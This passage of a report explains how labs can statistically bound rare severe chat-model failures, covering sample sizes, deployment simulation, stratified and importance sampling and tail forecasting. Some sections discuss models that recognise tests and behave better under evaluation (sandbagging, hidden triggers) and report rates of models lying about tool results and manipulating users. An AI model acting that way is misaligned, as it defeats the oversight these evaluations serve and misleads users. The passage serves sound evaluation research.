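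The design effect is an approximation, and a rough one for rare events. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate and lets these rates vary around the average. In the example with 120 families, a model that fails in 0.1% of sessions would pass 5% of the time if sessions were independent. This risk is 23% under the beta-binomial model and 41% if the effective sample size is put into the original formula. To bring the risk back to 5%, the lab would have to enlarge the test to about 6,100 sessions under the beta-binomial model or 10,200 using the effective sample size, with families of the same size.

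Adding more sessions to each family helps little. As the number of sessions in a family, m, grows, the family's effective size approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between its sessions. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of rewordings gives no more information than ten independent sessions. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for people's ratings of models. For a fixed budget, testing many different situations with one session each gives the best estimate of an overall failure rate.

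Repeating prompts still helps find failures that occur only sometimes. Broadwater gave four models the same 90 prompts, collecting three answers to each prompt at first and then up to 100. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts in the longer test. But 9,000 answers to 90 prompts are much better evidence of how a model handles those prompts than of how it handles others.

### Many kinds of harm

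A lab usually tests for several kinds of severe failure, such as threats, manipulation and confirming delusions. Adding tests doesn't weaken the protection of users if the model has to pass all of them. Berger proved in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* that this rule keeps the consumer's risk, the chance of releasing an unacceptable model, at the chosen level without any correction for the number of tests. If a model that makes too many threats passes the test for threats at most 5% of the time, having to pass nineteen other tests can't make its release more likely.

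This protection disappears if the lab allows one failed test, because a model that is terrible in one category and excellent in the others would then almost always pass.

A strict rule puts the producer at risk of having a good model rejected. Suppose a model has a failure rate of 0.01% in each of 20 categories, a tenth of the lot tolerance, and the lab allows no failures in 2,995 sessions per category. If the categories are independent, the model passes each test 74% of the time but passes all twenty only about once in 400 attempts. Under a plan that allows two failures in 5,320 sessions, with a consumer's risk of 10% per category, it would pass all twenty about 71% of the time. A lab with many categories therefore has good reason to allow a few failures in a larger sample.

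Publishing the results requires more care than using them to decide on a release. If a lab reports 20 upper bounds at 95% confidence each, at least one may well be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 20 are right, it can set the confidence for each at 99.75%. For a bound of 0.1%, that takes 5,989 sessions without a failure in each category, about twice as many as at 95%.

### Repeated attempts with revised models

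A lab that rejects a candidate normally retrains it and tests again. If it tests ten bad candidates, each with a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The lab then releases the version that passed, and its report describes a properly designed test with a consumer's risk of 5%. The same problem arises if the lab trains ten versions at once and submits whichever does best. Outsiders can't judge a test without failures unless they know how many candidates the lab tried.

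The remedy is to limit the risk across the whole series of attempts. If the lab plans ten attempts, allowing a risk of 0.5% for each keeps the total below 5%. At a lot tolerance of 0.1%, each attempt then needs 5,296 clean sessions. If the lab doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can allow 2.5% for the first and halve the risk for each later one, which keeps the total below 5% however many attempts it makes. At the same tolerance, the first attempt then needs 3,688 clean sessions and the fifth needs 6,459.

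This calculation assumes that each candidate gets new sessions. If the lab trains the model on the conversations it failed and then repeats them, the second test mainly measures whether the model has learned those conversations. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted similarly that repairing an ordinary program can introduce a new fault, with no limit to the possible damage. They thought the only way to become confident in a repaired program was to run it for a long time without any failure arising from the repair. Retraining can change a model's behaviour far beyond the conversations that prompted it, so failure-free sessions from an earlier candidate are weak evidence about the retrained model.

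### Prompts unlike real use

A test estimates the failure rate for the kinds of sessions it contains. A model might manipulate users in 2% of conversations about a break-up and never otherwise. If 5% of real sessions concern break-ups, its failure rate in real use is 0.1%. If only 0.5% of test sessions do, its failure rate in the test is 0.01%, and it passes the 2,995-session test 74% of the time. If the test contains no such sessions, the model always passes.

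Kaur measured how far two of the public suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use. Prompts within each suite were 3.1 to 3.5 times more similar to one another than to 9,089 real user queries. The two suites were about as far from each other as from real use, so they cannot serve as two independent checks on the same population. The suites may be closer to what deliberate attackers send, but the real queries, which represent ordinary conversations, are the right comparison for threats and manipulation aimed at ordinary users.

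Even a sample of real traffic represents only the lab's current users. Littlewood and Strigini noted that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that engineers had no method of predicting the failure rate in one environment from the rate in another. A model tested on programmers' conversations may behave differently when the lab offers it to teenagers.

The product can also change after testing. Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that statistical guarantees of this kind apply only to a fixed configuration. If a lab tests a model without memory and later turns memory on, it has released a configuration it didn't test. The same is true if it changes the system prompt, even though that is often the quickest way to fix a problem after release.

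### Failures late in a conversation

Bing's problems appeared in sessions of 15 or more questions, so a test with ten questions per session could have run for years without finding them. Long sessions take a lot of work to produce because a person or another model has to play the user convincingly throughout.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes the equivalent problem in aircraft. If a program's failure rate changes during a flight, engineers have to estimate it separately for each stage, starting each test from a state that the program could have reached by then. A chat lab can similarly give a new model the first 40 messages of a real conversation and let it continue. But those messages might have been different if the new model had been replying from the start.

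When a lab suspects where failures occur, it can test those sessions more heavily. Suppose a model fails in 10% of very long sessions, which are 1% of all sessions, and never in shorter ones. The lab would need to test 2,995 randomly chosen sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but only 29 very long ones. It can then weight the failure rate it measures by the share of very long sessions in real use.

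Some harm develops over more than one session. ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's beliefs for weeks, and a test that begins each session with a new simulated user can't reproduce that. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises people reviewing drug trials that report "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A lab that reports only the number of sessions leaves out how thoroughly it looked for failures and how long it followed each simulated user.

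### Models that distinguish tests from real use

The calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in experiments some models have performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, a pattern known as sandbagging. The concern for a release test is the opposite, that a model behaves better when tested. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because training on many test-like prompts could teach a model to be careful with prompts of that style without changing its other behaviour.

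If a model with a failure rate of 0.1% recognizes 90% of test sessions as tests and behaves perfectly in those, its failure rate in the test is 0.01%. The lab would need ten times as many sessions for the same assurance. If the model recognizes every test session, no number of sessions is enough. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses such a case, in which a model's outputs match those of a safe model except when an internal signal triggers misbehaviour. If that signal depends on features that are common in real use but rare in tests, a test of outputs alone provides little information about the risk after release.

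Kaur adds that combining several tests may not help. If one internal decision ("this is a test") governs the model's behaviour in all of them, the tests largely repeat the same observation. Realistic test sessions are harder for a model to recognise, and a lab can measure how often a model distinguishes them from real ones.

### Where the factory analogy fails

An inspector who tests half of a batch of 10,000 telephone parts is uncertain only about the other half, and one who tests every part has no uncertainty left. Testing can't cover a chat model's future sessions in this way. After 3,000 sessions without a severe failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% whether the model will have a million sessions or a billion, but that rate would mean up to 1,000 severe failures in the first case and up to 1 million in the second.

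A lab also can't remove failing sessions in advance, as an inspector removes defective parts from a rejected lot. A worn tool may spoil only some of the parts it makes, but all users have the same model, so a tendency to confirm delusions affects everyone whose conversation triggers it.

Failures concentrate in certain users. For example, two models might both fail severely in 0.1% of sessions, with each user having 20 sessions a week. If the first model's failures are spread evenly, each user has a 2% chance of at least one severe failure in a week. If the second model fails only with a vulnerable 2% of users, in 5% of their sessions, each of those users has a 64% chance and everyone else has none. Acceptance sampling rates the two models as equally good. Most people would consider the second worse, because it harms the same users week after week. In simulations by Williams and colleagues,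 training on ratings produced the second pattern.

To protect a group of users, a lab has to set a failure limit for that group and sample from it. If the group makes up 2% of users, showing that its failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 sessions with its members, all without failures. Getting that many from a random sample of all users would take about 150,000 sessions. The lab can use the smaller sample only if it can identify the group's members, and vulnerable users don't usually say that they are vulnerable.

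### What software engineers found first

Software engineers faced most of these problems decades ago, when airlines and power companies began to rely on computers. Like a model's failures, a program's failures come from its design, so every copy has them. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Observing one failure would take about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, and would still take 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

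Repairing the program after each failure didn't make the method practical. In one experiment they cite, removing six bugs reduced a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. Extrapolating this trend, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Returns diminish because testing finds the most frequent faults first and the rare ones later.

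These results are less discouraging for chat models than they look. A lab that would tolerate one severe failure in a million sessions needs about 3 million sessions without one, and it can run thousands at once, faster than people type. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes feasible when a system receives inputs slowly in use but engineers can supply them quickly in tests. Their strongest conclusions apply to systems that must almost never fail.

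Testing a model and its filter separately may not show how often both fail. Suppose a model makes a threat in 1 of 1,000 sessions, and a filter misses 1 in 1,000 threats. Multiplying these rates gives one visible threat per million sessions, which is valid only if the filter misses 1 in 1,000 of the threats that this particular model makes. The subtle threats that training failed to remove may also be the ones the filter overlooks. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. A lab therefore has to test the model and filter together, with a sample large enough to support the combined failure rate it wants to claim.

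Littlewood and Strigini also showed that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for some period without failure has an even chance of running for the same period again without failure. By this reasoning, a chat model that completes 3,000 test sessions without failure has an even chance of completing the next 3,000 without failure, and a service with a million sessions a day handles that many in about four minutes.

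An observer with good reasons for confidence could expect more, but those reasons need justification. If a lab's last five models all turned out to be safe and the next one resembles them, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives a 6 in 7 chance that the next one is safe, given no other information. Some statisticians nevertheless prefer to state their prior beliefs openly. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions when nobody has seen a failure, and that a deliberately cautious bound can mislead people who use it in later calculations.

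In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their original paper about 20 years later. They rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. They wrote that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, but that this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to the "oracle" that decides whether each result is correct.

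For a chat model, the oracle is the grader. Running more sessions answers the objection that a test is too small. Drawing sessions from real traffic, with extra ones from long conversations and vulnerable groups, largely answers the objection that they are unrepresentative or too alike. Neither helps if the model can detect that it is being tested or if the grader misses failures. A grader that catches half of all severe failures doubles the upper bound on the failure rate, so 3,000 sessions with no detected failures support a bound of 0.2% rather than 0.1%. If the grader never detects a certain kind of manipulation, even 3 million sessions will not reveal it.

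## How can rare failure rates be estimated before release?

A developer that already runs a chat service has a large number of conversations with its current model, which are probably similar to those people will have with the next one. It can replay a random sample of them with the new model and count the failures. If failures are too rare to measure this way, it can test risky conversations more heavily and correct for the imbalance, or measure how close the model comes to failing and extrapolate.

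### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI calls the replay method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
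3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 (only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer). Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 concerned disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others concerned dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing a tool's results.

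For GPT-5.4, the team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and a revised set on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so both sets were blind, but the team finished the revised set after users had the model. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

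The simplest test of the method is whether it can tell if a misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's usual tool for this is a set of "challenging prompts", real messages that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a category of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5 times. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were in one category, extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts could not show any change.

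The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

A forecaster could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was not significantly more accurate than this assumption overall (p = 0.66). It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The table shows failures per 100,000 replies for five of the categories.

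| Category | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment, including threats | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance, including manipulation | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The method was most accurate in the first row, where it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

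The last three rows come closest to the severe failures that matter here. In all three, the forecast was too low, and the previous model's rate would have been a better guess. These categories match severe failures only loosely, though. Harassment, for example, covers abusive text about anyone, so its rate isn't the rate at which the model threatens its users.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real failure rates, so any difference had to come from the test set-up. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users, which they have since fixed.

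Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web page or a file may have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools. In a trial on coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair initially chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

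### The safety margin these errors imply

A lab can use past forecast errors to decide how far below its limit a forecast should be. The actual rate was more than twice the forecast in five of the 20 categories, and more than three times the forecast in three of those five. The two largest underestimates were for extremism, where the actual rate was 3.5 times the forecast, and calculator hacking, where it was 21 times.

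If the next forecast's error is like these 20, there is a 1 in 21 chance that it will be the largest of all, and a 2 in 21 chance that it will be among the two largest. Dividing the limit by 3.5 therefore leaves a risk of about 10% that the true rate is over the limit, and dividing it by 21 leaves about 5%. The first margin is tolerable, but the second is very expensive:

| | Margin of 3.5 | Margin of 21 |
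|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable forecast, if the limit is 10 per 100,000 replies | 2.8 per 100,000 | 0.5 per 100,000 |
| Replies without a failure needed to support it, at 95% confidence | about 106,000 | about 620,000 |

The last row uses the rule of three because the lab has to allow for chance in its sample as well as errors in the simulation. The larger margin brings the forecast to about 1 in 200,000 messages, which OpenAI describes as the lowest frequency its experiments could be expected to measure.

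This calculation is rough. The 20 errors come from one release and one test set-up, so they are probably related, and a lab with a more faithful simulation could justify a smaller margin. But the method's past errors are too large for a forecast of 9 per 100,000 to prove that a model meets a limit of 10 per 100,000.

### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations are. GPT-5.2 was asked whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution" often showed that a transcript came from an evaluation. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were informally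 testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or overseen. Reasoning about oversight appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. On each of the three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

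These results largely reduce the concern that a model will behave well only because it recognises the test. Some concern remains because a model could recognise a test without writing this down, and similar averages don't show that it would behave identically in both settings.

### Replays by outsiders

An outside auditor has no access to a lab's logs but can use public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for consent to publish their chats.

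Estimates from WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This makes them useful as a warning, but a poor basis for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit. They may also be less accurate for other companies' models, since the conversations were originally with OpenAI's models.

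### What a replay leaves out

The new model writes only one reply, in a conversation that an older model helped to write. It may continue a manipulation already under way, but it can't build one up over several messages. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' estimates. That is reassuring for common misbehaviour, but manipulation that takes ten messages to develop could be too rare to visibly affect those estimates.

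The forecasts are also failure rates per reply, not per session. The method samples individual messages, so long conversations are more likely to be sampled than short ones.

The traffic was also incomplete. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The sample would therefore miss temporary chats about a marriage or a paranoid fear, as well as people whom a new feature attracts after release. Rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than they changed between releases, which suggests using the most recent traffic available.

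Replaying past conversations can also miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million conversations has a 90% chance of missing it. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily.

### Testing risky sessions more heavily

A lab that suspects where severe failures occur can use stratified sampling. It divides sessions into groups called strata, tests each group separately, and combines the results according to each group's share of real traffic:

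estimated failure rate = W₁ × (x₁ / n₁) + W₂ × (x₂ / n₂) + …

Here W is a stratum's share of real sessions, n is the number of sessions the lab tests from that stratum, and x is the number of those that fail.

Suppose 0.5% of sessions are risky and fail 2% of the time, while the rest fail 0.001% of the time. The overall rate is

0.005 × 0.02 + 0.995 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00011

or 0.011%, about 1 in 9,100. The lab can afford to test 10,000 sessions. A uniform random sample would include about 50 risky ones and find 1.1 failures on average, with a 33% chance of finding none. If the lab tests 5,000 risky and 5,000 ordinary sessions instead, it should find about 100 failures.

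But the estimate improves by much less than the increase in failures found. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is the square root of the sum of W²p(1 − p)/n over the strata, where W is each stratum's share of the population, p is its failure rate and n is its sample size.

| Risky sessions tested | Ordinary sessions tested | Failures expected | Standard error, as a share of the true rate |
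|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (uniform) | 9,950 | 1.1 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,820 | 8,180 | 36 | 35% |

The last row follows a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, which makes each stratum's sample size proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)). This allocation yields only about a third as many failures as the even split but gives a more precise estimate. A uniform sample would need about 74,000 sessions to match that precision. A lab doesn't know the failure rates in advance, so it has to guess them from a small pilot test.

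For a release decision, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate matters more than the standard error, and heavily targeting risky sessions can raise that bound. In the even split, the 5,000 ordinary sessions will probably contain no failures, but by the rule of three, the failure rate among ordinary sessions could still be as high as 0.06%. Adding the 0.01% from risky sessions gives an upper bound of about 0.07% for the whole service. A uniform sample of 10,000 sessions with one failure gives a bound of 0.047%. The even split would find about 90 times as many failures but give a higher bound, because it tests fewer ordinary sessions, where the failure rate is least certain. It is better to keep the random sample large and add risky sessions to it.

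### When the strata are wrong

The estimate also depends on W, and more testing within a stratum can't correct an error in W. If risky sessions make up 1% of traffic instead of the assumed 0.5%, the true failure rate is 0.021%, almost double the estimate. A lab that measured the share by reading 1,000 random sessions would find about five risky ones. The 95% confidence interval for the share would be about 0.16% to 1.2%, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.024%.

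An automatic classifier can sort millions of sessions, but it will misclassify some. The estimated failure rate will still be right on average, but an individual estimate may be badly wrong. Suppose the classifier recognises only 80% of the risky sessions and leaves the others in the ordinary stratum. A test of 5,000 ordinary sessions would then have an 86% chance of finding no failure, in which case the lab would estimate an overall rate of about 0.008%, which is too low. Otherwise the test would usually find exactly one failure, and the estimate would jump to about 0.028% because each ordinary session represents so much traffic.

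The worst error is to leave a group out of testing. If 0.1% of sessions are in a language the lab never tests, and 10% of those sessions fail, they add 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If the tested sessions fail at a rate of about 0.01%, the lab would report about half the true rate, and its confidence interval would not account for the missing group.

Pinterest, the image-sharing service, guards against this when it estimates each day how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, a continuous version of stratified sampling. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from an automatic model. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero.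 The estimate then weights each sampled item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much.

Across three policy areas, using the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but relying on it too heavily made the interval almost three times as wide as moderate use did, because a few items with a low chance of selection and a huge weight dominated the result. When the researchers made the risk scores less accurate, the estimates became less precise but stayed correct on average. A chat lab could choose conversations to replay in the same way, and Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling to extend deployment simulation to rarer failures.

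### Learning where the failures are

Stratified sampling is a simple case of importance sampling. In importance sampling, a tester draws inputs from a distribution with more failures and reweights the results. A computer can also learn that distribution. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 10 million uniformly chosen inputs. They tested three models on school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and found that failures clustered. For example, 82% of one model's errors on one problem came from versions containing the fraction 2/7.

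The method starts with random inputs, shifts towards those that caused failures, and repeats. At best, it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. However, it can't start shifting until an input causes a failure, and the researchers left out combinations of models and problems in which failures were too rare. Conversations also can't be broken down into a list of interchangeable parts, so a lab shouldn't expect a similar reduction in runs when testing for threats or manipulation.

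Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to a model's answers. A chat model chooses its words partly at random, so the same message may get a harmless reply a thousand times and a harmful one the next. The researchers made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activations, collected answers from it, and weighted every harmful answer by

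probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

A rare failure rate can be estimated by sampling answers from an unsafe version of the model and weighting each failure by how likely the original model is to give the same answer. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a failing answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This took a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as asking the original model repeatedly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which a lab has for its own models but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

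The experiments also show that testing one answer per request can miss harmful ones. For one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of a set of harmful requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. In one case, innocent rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. An accurate estimate for one message is therefore a poor guide to the risk when another user asks the same thing in different words.

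Other methods approach a rare failure in stages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. As the original model writes, the method repeatedly shifts computation to the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to prompts. For example, the method finds the worst tenth of cases, then the worst tenth of cases like those, and so on, and multiplies the proportions. Three such stages reach a failure with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

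This approach works without access to the model's internals, but it needs a graded score that shows when the model is getting closer to failure. Eshra and colleagues used the length and repetitiveness of responses, which are easy to score. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

### Extrapolating from near misses

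If no test session fails, a lab can still measure how close the worst ones came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, p, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour each time someone sends it. A query that fails once in 10,000 attempts will probably pass a test, but its elicitation probability is more informative than the pass.

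The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which spreads out very small values. They then rely on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind estimates of once-in-a-century floods. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a high score falls roughly in a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

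They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the real deployment.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 1 in 10,000. On this scale, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Extending the line shrinks it by another third for each tenfold increase in queries:

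| Queries | Expected probability for the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

If a lab ran each of the first 1,000 queries once, it would almost certainly see no failures. But the forecast is that someone will eventually send a query that fails about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information, using Claude models from 2024. They generated large sets of requests, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too high are less dangerous, since they make a lab more cautious. But the average error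 was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

In a second set of experiments, the model answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 100,000 different sets of instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of an unwanted answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no instructions in the test had raised that probability above 50%. These questions are closer to ordinary use, but choosing an answer from a list is still very different from manipulating someone in conversation.

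The failure rate is the average of p over all queries, not the highest p. The chance of at least one failure can be substantial even if no single query is very risky. If 90,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, that chance is 59%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined chance, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they used 1,000 test queries.

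Measuring p for manipulation would also take a lot of computation. In most of the misuse experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. A manipulative reply can make someone feel guilty in countless ways, so a lab would have to sample and grade many replies to each query. The researchers tried repeated sampling on a smaller scale, with 100 to 500 replies per query, and in three cases out of four they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. The importance sampling of Angell and colleagues could reduce the computation needed.

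### When the tail changes shape

The straight-line forecast applies only to the kinds of query in the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts labelled toxic in the WildChat dataset. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 other prompts.

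A rare kind of input can be missing from the test and still appear after release. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test set contained no attacks, its highest scores came from ordinary prompts and gave no information about the attacks. A tail forecast based on those scores would therefore leave out the attacks, just as a stratified estimate leaves out failures in a stratum that was never sampled.

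Angell and colleagues report more accurate forecasts, but their forecasting task was easier. They randomly divided 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so rewordings of the same request could end up both in the test and among the supposedly unseen queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. The training needs safeguards, because a version without them improved the forecast but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. They trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters. They also warn that training may lower a model's risk score without making it safer, so a lab should check the result with measurements that it did not use in training.

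### Simulating long conversations

Manipulation is most likely to appear in long conversations, which the methods so far mostly don't cover. A lab can produce such conversations with an unreleased model by having another language model play the user.

Conversation length matters for some failures. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared harmful requests made in one message with simulated conversations that approached the same goal step by step. All three assistants tested gave much more harmful responses in the conversations. But the simulated users were trying to obtain something harmful, and a model that gives in to them won't necessarily manipulate a person who wants advice.

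*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tests models in conversations with simulated users, each of whom has a personality and a hidden goal and adapts to what the model writes. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 5 to play the users after five experts rated several candidates for realism without knowing which model was which. The conversations have at most six turns, far fewer than the roughly 15 questions at which Bing's problems began.

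Longer simulations are harder to trust because simulated users often lose track of their goals as a conversation goes on, according to *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026). The paper also cites work in which training the simulator to write more like real people significantly lowered the tested system's measured performance, so an unrealistic simulated user can make a model look better than it is. Research reviewed in *TurnFlow* (2026) shows that behaviour also varies substantially with the model that plays the user and the personality it is given, so a lab could change its measured failure rate just by choosing a different simulator.

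Researchers have begun to compare simulated users with real ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) was built because no benchmark tested whether simulators are good stand-ins for people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a similar framework and urges caution about using simulated users to evaluate chatbots. A lab can run its own check by simulating long conversations with a model it has already released and comparing the failure rate with that in real long conversations. OpenAI applied the same idea to single replies by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic.

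Angell and colleagues suggest combining a simulated user with importance sampling, but haven't tried it. Each conversation's weight is the product of the weights of the model's replies, so the weights quickly become unstable as conversations get longer. If each reply's weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, then after 20 replies a few conversations have very large weights and most have weights near zero. A thousand such conversations would be about as informative as 12 ordinary ones.

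### What each method can bound

| Method | What it can estimate | What it can't bound |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | how often the next reply fails in recent traffic, down to about 1 in 200,000 messages | failures that build up over several replies, or arise from new uses |
| Stratified sampling | the overall failure rate, with fewer tests | failures in groups that the lab left out |
| Importance sampling of answers | the chance of failure in a given conversation, even if it is very small | how often such conversations occur |
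| Tail forecasting | how risky the worst of many similar queries will be | risks from kinds of query missing from the test |
| Simulated users | whether failures develop in long conversations | how often they occur with real people |

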